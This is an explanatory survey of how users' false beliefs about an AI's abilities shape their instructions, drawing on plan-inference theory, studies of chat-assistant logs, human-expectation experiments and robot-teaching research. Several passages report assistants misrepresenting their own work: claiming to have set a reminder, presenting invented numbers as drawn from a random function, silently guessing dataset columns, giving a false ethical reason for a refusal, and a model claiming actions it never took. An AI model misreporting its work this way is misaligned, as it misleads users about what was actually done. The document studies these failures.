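# Inferring what users want when their instructions rest on false beliefs about an AI's abilities

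## What an instruction reveals about its author's beliefs

When users give an AI system an instruction, their wording reflects both the outcome they want and what they believe the system can do. Those beliefs are often wrong, and a system that follows the wording exactly may then do less than the user wanted, or something different. The problem of working out what the user wanted in such cases has roots in the philosophy of language, automated planning, the psychology of how people interpret one another's behaviour, and, more recently, the testing of language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

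Suppose a user gives forty scanned tables to an AI agent, here a language model that can work through long tasks with files and tools, and tells it to transcribe five at a time and stop after each batch. She may think the agent will start dropping rows if it takes on more than five, or she may want to check each batch before the next begins. If the agent can transcribe all forty in one run just as accurately, and she was only worried about dropped rows, the seven interruptions don't help her. But if she wanted to check the work, an agent that runs straight through removes the pauses she asked for.

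A capability belief is a person's belief, right or wrong, about what a given AI system can and cannot do. The user who fears dropped rows is making an error of underestimation, because she believes that the system lacks an ability it has. Overestimation is the belief that the system has an ability it lacks. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the logs of a chat assistant that had no web access. A user pasted in a link and wrote "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast", referring to a programming library for forecasting. The user's intended goal, meaning the outcome they wanted rather than the steps they prescribed for reaching it, was presumably working code, and pasting in the text of the page would have served that goal just as well.

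An agent that receives such an instruction can follow it as worded (literal execution) or depart from the wording to serve the goal it has inferred (reinterpretation). Either can be wrong, and the consequences of a mistake vary from case to case.

### From goal and belief to wording

Philosophers of language have long studied the link between asking and believing. Cohen and Perrault's *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979) starts from the philosopher John Searle's conditions for a proper request, which include that the hearer can do the act and that the speaker believes this. The paper recasts requesting as an operator in a planning system, meaning an action with preconditions and effects. Two of the preconditions concern ability. The speaker must believe that the hearer can do the act, and that the hearer believes this too. The operator doesn't require that the hearer can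 actually do it, because people plan with the beliefs they have. The effect of the request is that the hearer comes to believe that the speaker wants the act done.

On this account, a sincere request is evidence that the user believes the AI can do what she asks. Someone who asks an assistant to read a web page probably thinks that it can. A request for five tables at a time implies that the user thinks the agent can manage five, but leaves open whether she thinks it could manage forty. The inference also depends on the user having thought about the request. O'Brien and colleagues found prompts that looked like pasted homework, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, and could not tell whether the students expected a screenshot or had copied the whole assignment without reading it closely.

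Question-answering programs before Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986) worked out users' plans on the assumption that user and program held the same beliefs about what actions do. Pollack dropped this assumption and treated a plan as a state of mind. To have a plan, a person must believe that she can carry out each act in it, that the acts together will achieve the goal, and that each act plays a part. She must also intend the acts as a way of reaching the goal. Any of these beliefs can be false, so someone who plans to call the hospital to ask how Kathy is feeling has a plan even if Kathy has already gone home.

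Pollack's main example concerns a mail system's controls, well before anyone had a chat assistant to misjudge, but it has the same shape. A user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions to "faculty-read only". There are several ways for this to go wrong:

- No such setting exists. A helpful reply mentions this and adds that moving the file into a password-protected directory will keep Tom out.
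- The setting exists and the user can apply it, but Tom is the system manager, and file permissions do not bind the system manager. The act works and the goal still fails.
- The user knows that Tom is on the faculty. Now no obvious belief connects the step to the goal, and the request is incoherent to the person hearing it.

As the incoherent case shows, to make sense of a mistaken request an observer must find some belief, possibly a false one, under which the step would have served the goal. Pollack gives rules for finding such a belief. In one, the observer takes something she knows to be true, removes a condition, and supposes that the user believes the simpler version. For example, she knows that permissions shut out everyone outside the group except the system manager, and she supposes that the user has missed the exception. Pollack built the method into a demonstration program, SPIRIT,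 which handled only a few examples about computer mail. The program showed that the reasoning could be mechanised, but gave little evidence of how often it would succeed.

Two recent works extend the picture in opposite directions. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, a benchmark of whether agents take account of users' mistaken beliefs, describe where the belief comes from. The user sees only part of the situation, interprets it in the light of her background and preferences, arrives at a belief, and issues a request that fits the belief. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe how a plan turns into words. In their model a person with a goal works out a joint plan, covering her own actions and the assistant's. When she decides to speak, she runs the plan forward some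 number of steps, keeps the salient actions, picks a few of those at random, and puts them into a sentence. Joined together, the pieces make a chain:

> what the person has seen and knows → beliefs, including the capability belief
>
> goal + beliefs → plan for the person and the AI → instruction

Information goes missing at each arrow. The plan is a list of things to do, with no record of why they seemed necessary, and the sentence mentions only some of them. Different pairs of goal and belief can therefore end in identical words. The forty tables allow at least these:

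| What the user wants | What the user believes about the agent | Would she keep the stops if she knew what it can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Forty transcribed tables, soon | It drops rows after about five tables | No |
| Forty tables that she has looked over herself, however good the agent is | It could do all forty accurately | Yes |
| Forty accurate tables | It makes errors in every batch, so someone has to check | Probably not |

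A user's wish to check the batches can itself come from a belief about the agent's abilities, as when she checks only because she expects errors. In both underestimation rows she wants the stops, given what she believes, so the agent needs to consider whether she would still want them if her belief were corrected. It cannot tell this from the instruction alone, and how much weight each row deserves depends on how common such goals and beliefs are.

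### The vocabulary of planning

Most formal work on this inference borrows its terms from the mathematics of sequential decisions. An *agent* in the general sense is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, so the user is one too, although everyday usage reserves the word for the AI system. A *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as which tables are finished, which contain errors, and whether the agent is waiting. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as transcribing another table or stopping. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a state or a step is, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. States, actions, transition function and reward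 together make up a *Markov decision process*, provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A *demonstration* is a record of the states someone passed through and the actions she took while doing a task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations to infer the reward she seems to have been pursuing. In psychology, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people use a similar method, *inverse planning*, to exercise *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to others. In inverse planning, an observer expects others to plan more or less rationally towards their goals, given their beliefs about the world, and infers which goals would have made their behaviour sensible.

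"More or less" needs a definition, since an observer who expected perfect planning would be at a loss after one false step. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it in terms of cost. For a single person choosing an action $a$ in a state $s$, it comes to

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C(s,a')}}$$

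where $C(s,a)$ is the expected cost of reaching the goal if the person begins with $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the cheaper option. Suppose that one route to a goal takes three steps and another takes five, at a cost of one per step. With $\beta = 1$ she is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to take the short route. With $\beta = 2$ the ratio is about 55, and with $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random.

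The formula doesn't specify whose estimate of the cost goes into $C$. A capability belief is a belief about the part of the transition function that covers the AI's own actions. In the true transition function, "transcribe all forty" leads to forty good tables. In the user's internal model, her picture of how actions change the world, it may lead to thirty-five tables with missing rows. Working in batches of five is therefore efficient under her model, though slow under the true function. An observer who computes $C$ from the true function, as many models of goal inference do, will find her instruction mildly irrational or conclude that she must value the stops for themselves. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) state in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* that the person acting and the person watching share one model of the environment. This assumption is reasonable for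 their experiments, but it excludes false capability beliefs.

### Five things that resemble a false capability belief

**False beliefs about the task** are closely related to false beliefs about an AI's abilities, and much of the research concerns them. Ruan and colleagues describe a user who sees the error message ModuleNotFoundError, concludes that a software package is missing, and tells the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment that lacks it. The user is right that the agent can reinstall packages but wrong about the computer. Ruan and colleagues call this a belief-reality mismatch, meaning that an assumption behind the request is false of the actual situation. A false belief about the agent's abilities can also produce a mismatch, but if an agent spots a wrong diagnosis of an error message, that doesn't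 show that it would spot a wrong belief about itself. It can correct the package case by inspecting the machine, whereas the tables case requires knowledge of what the agent can do.

A **vague request** leaves something out without getting anything wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example "Can you pass me the red key?", said in a puzzle with several red keys. The speaker may know which key she needs and what the assistant can do, and her own movements usually show which key she means. Ruan and colleagues had software experts annotate omissions and errors separately in 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents. The opening instruction was incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14 and both in 9, so finding a gap in a request does not rule out a mistake in it. Vagueness can also hide what a user believes the assistant can do. Programmers in O'Brien and colleagues' logs often asked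 questions like "will this one work or no?" about a piece of code. Some may have thought the assistant would run it, while others probably wanted an opinion. The annotators could not agree on which, and dropped the category.

A mistaken instruction can also be a **slip**. Alanqary and colleagues had people watch an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one sequence it built "paer", and viewers settled on "pear" as the goal once all four letters were up. The mistake can be explained without assuming that the agent held a false belief. The same work separates two further kinds of mistake, dropping a block in the wrong place and failing to plan far enough ahead, as when someone leaves home without the keys. The boundary between a slip and bad planning is a matter of degree, since a person who turns back for the keys after one step outside has probably slipped, while one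 who turns back at the bus stop has probably planned badly. Unlike a false belief, a slip can usually be corrected without learning anything new about the world. A user who types "stop after each bath" instead of "batch" can fix the instruction without being told about the agent's abilities.

A **real preference about method** is the hardest of the five to tell apart from underestimation, because both produce detailed steps. For example, a teacher may ask for a long division worked out line by line because pupils will copy the steps. OpenAI made the same distinction in its documentation for developers using GPT-5.5. It advised them to cut detailed step-by-step guidance and let the model choose the path, "unless the product requires that path". Of the 47 flawed instructions Ruan and colleagues annotated, they traced 25 to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to a category that combines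 personal preference with prior experience and expertise, so the counts don't show how many users simply liked doing things a certain way.

A single sentence can also express both a preference and a false belief. One user in O'Brien and colleagues' logs asked the text-only assistant to draw a picture of a Gaussian curve, received a Python script that would plot it, and objected, "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window". The user was wrong to believe that the assistant could draw, but did want a picture rather than a program, and correcting the belief would not have made the script more welcome.

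The last category is the **deliberate test of the system**. Another user, playing a chess-like game with the same assistant, had it call a random function to choose the rook's moves. The assistant made up numbers and reported them as if it had drawn them. Some turns later, the user began asking how the function worked and whether the assistant had invented the numbers. By then the user was no longer relying on the ability, but checking whether it existed. Prompts such as "1+1" may also be tests. O'Brien and colleagues excluded formulaic jailbreaks, prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules, but they accept that one can rarely tell from a transcript whether a user is mistaken or experimenting. They therefore say that the prompts they counted *presuppose* an absent ability, and treat the belief behind the prompt as an inference.

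### True of one deployment, false of another

Whether a belief about an AI's abilities is true depends on the product, how it is configured, the date and the user's payment plan. The chat assistant in O'Brien and colleagues' logs ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Its hosts passed along only the model's name, the conversation and a few settings, and it could not browse the web, accept file uploads or run code. The same models could have searched the web if the hosts had configured it. A user who had watched another assistant open links and expected this one to do the same was generalising sensibly from a similar-looking product. OpenAI added a Python interpreter for GPT-4 in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default, so the belief "it can run my code" was true for some ChatGPT users and false for others in the same year.

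A user's belief about a model's limits can be true when they write an instruction but underestimate the versions that follow. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted in April that OpenAI had released prompting advice along with developer access to GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, shorter prompts that describe the outcome usually work better with the model than process-heavy ones. A developer might have been right to write out twenty steps for an earlier model, but those steps can stay in the file after they are no longer needed. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the deleted text may never have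 had any effect, so the figure doesn't measure how much of it once compensated for a real weakness. It does show how many unneeded instructions can accumulate, even when a system's own makers write them.

An instruction is evidence of what its author believed, when she wrote it, about the system she had in mind. Saved prompts, templates and shared scripts may be months old or written by someone else. For example, a user may have copied "five at a time" from a colleague who worked with a weaker model, and may have no belief of her own about the batch size.

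The agent must also judge its own abilities correctly. Advice on what a model can do goes out of date quickly and varies between models sold at the same time. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, for example, covers sixteen Claude models and begins with the places where a single model behaves differently. Users cannot settle the question just by asking the assistant. O'Brien and colleagues found conversations in which the assistant claimed abilities that its deployment did not have, and others in which it correctly denied an ability but the user insisted that it had it.

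## How people misjudge what AI systems can do

To measure a false capability belief, researchers have to know what a person believed and what the system could really do. Both are uncertain in most chat logs. O'Brien and colleagues could check what the assistant in their logs lacked, because the code that ran it is public.

### Abilities that users took for granted

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats that people held with a free assistant between April 2023 and May 2024. O'Brien and colleagues kept the 11,429 English-language chats that contained Python code. Language models screened these for eight kinds of mistaken expectation, and at least one researcher read each conversation they flagged. Removing duplicates and chats partly in other languages left 754. In 450 of these, a prompt presupposed an ability the assistant did not have.

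Four kinds of expectation account for nearly all of the 450. The table shows how common each was, how often the assistant explicitly refused, and how many users made the same mistake in more than one conversation.

| What the prompt presupposed | Conversations | With an explicit refusal | Users who repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online resource | 221 | 25.3% | 18% (26 of 144) |
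| Working out a sum or equation as a calculator would | 85 | 25.9% | 9% (7 of 77) |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% (7 of 70) |
| Producing a picture, plot, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | none of 62 |

The other four were rare: memory of earlier conversations (8), access to the user's own computer (7), knowledge of the latest software versions (6), and a typed command to clear the session (5). A few conversations fell into more than one category.

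Many of the web-access prompts offered a link as documentation. Others asked for a program to extract data from a particular page or file. In these cases, the assistant's lack of web access was easy to overlook because it could write a plausible program without seeing the data. One user wanted to read a weather dataset from a link. The assistant wrote code that used columns called Month, Day and Hour, which the file did not contain. When the program crashed, the assistant told the user to make sure the dataset had those columns, and did not mention that it had guessed their names.

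The algebra category is a little different from the rest. A user who types "7.64*22.4" is treating the assistant as a calculator, and O'Brien and colleagues count this as a potential misconception even if the answer is right, because a language model without tools doesn't work like one. The user may still be right to expect a correct answer, at least for easy calculations, but on harder problems the difference can lead to wrong answers. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant offered two combinations that did add up to 389, but one included a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the list.

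These counts don't show how common false beliefs are among users. The screening may have missed cases, so O'Brien and colleagues treat the counts as lower bounds. A prompt is also only a proxy for what its author believed, and the team flagged 79 of the 450 conversations as possible pasted coursework. When three of the researchers sorted the same 30 conversations into the categories, their agreement beyond chance was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences and tightened a definition.

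All eight categories concern overestimation. A user who thought the assistant could not translate a program into another language, and so never asked, left no prompt to count. The logs therefore cannot show whether overestimation is more common than underestimation.

### What users got back

A false belief might not last long if the system corrected it at once. O'Brien and colleagues found five kinds of reply, which differ in how much a user could learn from them:

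- A refusal, such as "I am not able to browse the internet".
- A qualified answer. The assistant might write a program for extracting data from a page it had not seen, using invented labels, and add that the details would depend on the page's structure.
- A different task in place of the one requested. A user who asked for 56^79 times 9206 received a Python script for working it out.
- Fabricated compliance. A user wanted a reminder to call someone in two days, and the assistant replied that it had set one for 2 p.m.
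- An attempt that mentions no limit. In what looked like a homework problem, the assistant put the Earth's effective temperature at about 0.6 kelvin, where the conventional answer is about 255. The user went on to the next problem.

One conversation could contain several of these. O'Brien and colleagues counted only refusals, which they found by searching the assistant's replies for phrases like "I cannot" and "I don't have access to". At least one appeared in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The search misses indirect admissions, and not every refusal it catches was accurate. In one, the assistant declined to extract data from a website because doing so "is unethical", when it actually had no web access.

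Refusals were most common for pictures and other non-text output, perhaps because in a text-only chat it is much harder to fake a picture than to pretend to have read a web page. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers labelled the conversations. If a user asked for a plot and seemed content with a Python script, the researchers did not count the request as a misconception, since the user may have wanted a script all along. This rule removed many conversations that went smoothly, which raised the share of refusals. The web-access category had no such rule, so the gap between the refusal rates (62.9% and 25.3%) probably overstates the real difference.

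Repeated mistakes follow a similar pattern. O'Brien and colleagues could not identify users by account, so they treated each IP address as one user, although several people can share an address and one person can have several. The web-access prompts came from 144 addresses. Of these, 26 sent such prompts in two or more conversations, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all the web-access conversations. The requests for non-text output came from 62 addresses, each in only one conversation.

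One explanation is that people learn from failures they can see. Someone who asks for a picture and gets none knows at once that the request failed, while someone who gets a convincing summary of a page the assistant never opened has no reason to stop asking for summaries. Another is that some users dropped out. If people who met a refusal went to another product, and people who received a fabricated summary came back, the logs would look the same even if nobody's beliefs had changed. O'Brien and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart.

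The models behind the assistant date from 2023 and 2024, so a user who expects web access or code execution today will more often be right. But false reports of success have also occurred in a later model. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report that describes OpenAI's o3 claiming to have taken actions it had not.

### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test everything an assistant might do, so people try a few things and extrapolate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people extrapolate in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In an online survey, each participant read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks,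 including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, learning whether a model answered one correctly didn't change people's estimates of whether it could answer the other. For example, most people don't judge whether a model can add by whether it can answer a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those in the survey. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's answer was right. People evidently extrapolate in a regular enough way for BERT to predict which pairs will change their estimates.

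BERT also predicted that mistakes would change people's minds more often than successes, with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to an easy question about colour did little to raise expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. This would be a sensible way to judge a person, but it can fail in either direction with a language model, which may miss an easy question and answer a hard one. A model may also miss one of two questions that look almost identical. For example, Llama-2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions, then got a very similar puzzle wrong.

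Vafa and colleagues argue from this that a better model can serve people worse. Benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, but in ordinary use people decide which questions to hand over, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. The performance that matters is then

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $t$ is 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the questions people give to $f$ that are question $x$.

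Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first. After trying both, a user correctly decides to give A only arithmetic, and A is right every time. B's success with multivariable calculus leads her to conclude that it can do all mathematics, so she gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, B is right two thirds of the time, a lower success rate than A's even though B can do everything A can. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models related in this way, provided neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some way of choosing questions gives the weaker one the higher success rate. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

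A success rate also ignores how much work gets done. In the example, B gives the user twice as many correct answers as A, along with some wrong ones. Whether she is worse off depends on how much a wrong answer costs her. Vafa and colleagues build this into their comparison of eight real models, where each question receives the score

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, $b$ is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. The score is high when people correctly expect the model to succeed or fail. A user with a given $\alpha$ gives the model a question when her $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This threshold is 50% when $\alpha = 1$ and 99% when $\alpha = 99$.

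GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold, with 0.569 when scores are rescaled to a maximum of 1. At the 99% threshold it scored lowest, with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored highest, with 0.392. This reversal fits the argument, but all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other there, and each score is an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs in the calculation also came from BERT's predictions of how people would react to a single answer, whereas regular users see many. The argument is sound, but these numbers are only weak evidence that GPT-4's users were worse off in high-stakes work.

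The same habits can also lead users to underestimate a model. A user who watches a model fail at something easy may stop giving it harder tasks that it could do, or may start writing detailed steps for those tasks.

### Confidence in answers already given

To extrapolate from an AI's earlier answers, people also need to know which ones were right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge this. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

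The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. Users normally don't see these numbers. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% of the time for GPT-4o mini. People's estimates were higher for the correct answer only 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

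People also trusted the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions too much overall. It is hard to say how much they would overtrust the models in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When participants rejected the model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

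In a second experiment with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how sure each explanation sounded and how long it was. People sensibly gave lower estimates when an explanation included "I am not sure." But longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, so the experiment did not test how people would behave with an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence.

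A person can misjudge one answer and still have a fair idea of what the system does well. But people judge an AI's abilities mostly by the answers they have seen, so if wrong answers look as good as right ones, they will tend to ask for too much next time. Asking the model in advance whether it can do a task isn't reliable either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports a 2025 experiment in which models estimated their chances of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

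### Teaching a robot without seeing what it has learned

Experiments on robot teaching can measure both overestimates and underestimates of ability, because the researchers decide what the robot is able to learn. The beliefs they measure are specifically about what the robot has learned so far. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, describe how these beliefs affect teaching. A teacher cannot see what the robot has learned, so she watches it try a few things, combines what she sees with her prior assumptions, and chooses her next demonstration to fill the gaps she thinks remain. If she is wrong about the gaps, she demonstrates the wrong things or stops at the wrong time. In two experiments with 30 and 36 people, feedback based on this account improved teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180% compared with unguided teaching.

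Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, measured the belief itself. They asked 87 people online to teach a virtual robot to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. The teachers chose objects to demonstrate, and afterwards rated how well the robot had learned each rule. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

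$$\text{discrepancy} = \text{teacher's rating} - \text{robot's actual performance}$$

A positive discrepancy means the teacher overestimated the robot, and a negative one means she underestimated it. If she rated its grasp of a rule at 0.9 and it sorted the relevant objects with 0.6 accuracy, the discrepancy would be +0.3.

Each participant taught one of three kinds of robot, first without feedback and then with it. In the feedback round, the robot moved towards the bin it predicted was correct before the teacher demonstrated the answer. One kind of robot could learn both rules and started with no bias towards either. With feedback, its teachers became more confident in it although it performed about as well as before, and the gap between their confidence and its performance shrank, which implies that they had been underestimating it. Another kind of robot could not perceive shape, so it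 could not learn the rule for the outer ring. Without feedback, teachers tended to believe that it had learned the rule anyway, and with feedback many realised that it had not.

Better information also changed what people taught. A third kind of robot began with a strong preference for the nearest bin, which is wrong for most objects in the outer ring. Feedback led its teachers to demonstrate more outer-ring objects, which improved the robot's performance. Teachers of the robot that could not perceive shape also showed it more outer-ring objects, and they taught for longer before accepting that it would not learn.

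Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, although Huang and colleagues tried to limit this with a trial task and a quiz beforehand. They also ran a version with 17 students and a physical robot, which signalled its guess by turning its head towards a bin. Only nine students understood what the movement meant. For those nine, feedback improved their estimates for the inner-ring rule only, and for the others it made no difference.

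In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked whether feedback works better if it accounts for what the teacher was trying to do. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a sudoku-like puzzle with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. On each of up to 25 turns, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed her intention in at most ten words. The robot received only the tokens, not the words, so a teacher who meant to convey "large" but showed three small tokens would teach it "small".

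One group of 50 received feedback based on a mismatch score. A language model matched each teacher's words to the list of concepts that the robot could learn, and the score for the turn was

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{concepts learned that the teacher intended}}{\text{all concepts learned}}$$

or 1 if the robot learned nothing. The formula overlooks concepts that the teacher intended and the robot missed. A teacher who aims for colours and shapes but conveys only colours should score 0 by this formula, a perfect match, yet Richter and colleagues give 0.5 in their own worked example. Another group of 50 found out only whether the robot had learned anything on the last turn, and the remaining 50 received no feedback of either kind. All three groups could watch the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth turn.

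The group with intention-based feedback averaged 81% of the maximum score, compared with 73% for the group told only whether learning had happened and 68% for the group without feedback. The difference from the no-feedback group is fairly clear. The more interesting difference, from the group with simpler feedback, was only just significant in a one-sided test ($t = 1.66$, $p < 0.05$). A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that intention-based feedback lowers scores, would give a $p$ of about 0.10.

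It is also doubtful that the teachers with intention-based feedback understood the robot better. Richter and colleagues infer that they did from how quickly the robot learned. But on a five-point scale, these teachers gave an average of 2.06 to the statement that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, slightly below the 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. They may have just dropped whatever got a bad score. If so, people can get better at instructing a machine while still misunderstanding it, and a good instruction is poor evidence that the person's beliefs about the machine are true.

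### What people expect of agents

For current AI agents, most of the evidence comes from interviews and observation. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Each person did two tasks while thinking aloud. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

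Some participants expected too much. One assumed that Operator could produce slides by itself, and was surprised when it asked them to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. Operator only needed them to log in, but the participant thought it was asking them to make the slides, and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

Other participants underestimated the agent. Some believed they had to break the task up and give the agent one step at a time, so their opening prompt contained only the first step. The agent could have done the whole job, but it treated that step as the entire task, which left them feeling stuck. Another participant expected to have to supply source material for a presentation, but the agent did the research and organised it into slides without any. Shome and colleagues do not say how many participants behaved this way.

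Low trust can be mistaken for underestimation. A person can think that an agent is able to book a flight and still prefer to do it themselves. The participant who was impressed by the slides said they would plan a holiday manually first and compare, because "I still don't trust it completely". Another did not want to hand over a Google password.

The participants also had trouble learning from failures. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one technical error, often because a website blocked the agent. Operator tended to freeze without an error message, and some people didn't notice the problem or blamed their own computer. Like the users in O'Brien and colleagues' logs who received summaries of pages the AI hadn't read, they had little sign that the system had failed. OpenAI has since folded Operator into another product, so some of these difficulties may have disappeared.

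People can form expectations of an AI system before they type anything. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of job applicants who faced automated interviews, five interviewees said that phrases such as "AI-based" in invitation emails had led them to expect something advanced. One said that the word "AI" had made them expect a conversation. Experience with chatbots had also led people to expect similar help from the automated interviewer.

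*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and tended to see them as a single, unified intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise. This could be consistent with Vafa and colleagues' finding that people usually infer nothing about one answer from another, because someone who already believes a system is good at everything has no reason to change her mind after one more correct answer.

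*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) provides the most direct link between people's beliefs about an AI's abilities and how they word instructions. It compares how people specify long pieces of work for a human colleague and for an AI. Participants gave colleagues open-ended briefs and gave the AI rigid, prescriptive ones. The researchers connect this difference to what participants assumed about the AI's reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity. A rigid brief can be the right choice for a system that needs one, so the comparison shows that beliefs affect instructions, but not that the beliefs were false.

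None of these studies measures how often people underestimate the agents they now use. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formally defines underestimation as a worker believing that a larger AI system turns its size into performance less well than it really does. It argues that underestimation is often worst where working with AI would help most, but it relies on a theoretical model and earlier research, not new measurements of workers' beliefs. Huang and colleagues' discrepancy scores are still the closest thing to a direct measurement, and they come from a simple sorting task in 2019. Underestimation of agents is hard to observe because people rarely ask for what they think is impossible. Shome and colleagues learned about the unnecessary source material only because the agent went ahead without it and the participant mentioned being surprised.

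## Impossible steps, needless steps and missing prohibitions

A user who overestimates an agent may ask for steps it cannot carry out. A user who underestimates it may add steps it doesn't need, and may leave out prohibitions on acts she thinks it cannot perform and requests she thinks are beyond it. Her wording will not show that these are missing. The table gives an example of each problem, from a user who wants forty scanned tables transcribed.

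| Effect on the instruction | Example | What the user believes | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible step | "Phone the archive about the missing page" | The agent can make phone calls | She wants the page, and may not mind how it arrives |
| A needless step | "Stop after every five tables" | The agent drops rows in longer runs | Little about whether she likes the stops |
| A missing prohibition | She doesn't mention editing the original scans | The agent cannot change them | Nothing about whether she would allow it |
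| A request never made | She adds up the columns herself | The agent cannot do reliable arithmetic | Nothing about whether she would like help |

### An impossible step

An agent that cannot make phone calls can still write to the archive, and the user would probably be satisfied, because the call was only a way of getting the page. Other impossible steps have no such replacement. In O'Brien and colleagues' logs, the user who asked for a picture of a Gaussian curve wanted the picture itself but received plotting code. Someone who could run Python would get the same picture more slowly, but the code would be useless to anyone who couldn't. Whether a substitute works therefore depends on the user's abilities as well as the goal.

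One way to tell a means from an end is to check whether the rest of the plan uses the result. When a programmer shares a link to documentation and asks for code based on it, the code depends on the page's text, so opening the link is only a means. The request for a Gaussian curve didn't mention any further use for the picture, which suggests that the picture was the end. If the user had added that it was for a slide, an image file from any program would have been enough. This test can mislead because people often don't mention what they will do with a result.

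The best substitute may look quite different from what the user requested. The user who had the assistant call a random function for the rook's moves presumably wanted moves that neither side had chosen. The assistant made up numbers that looked random but weren't, so they didn't serve that purpose. Rolling a die at home would have.

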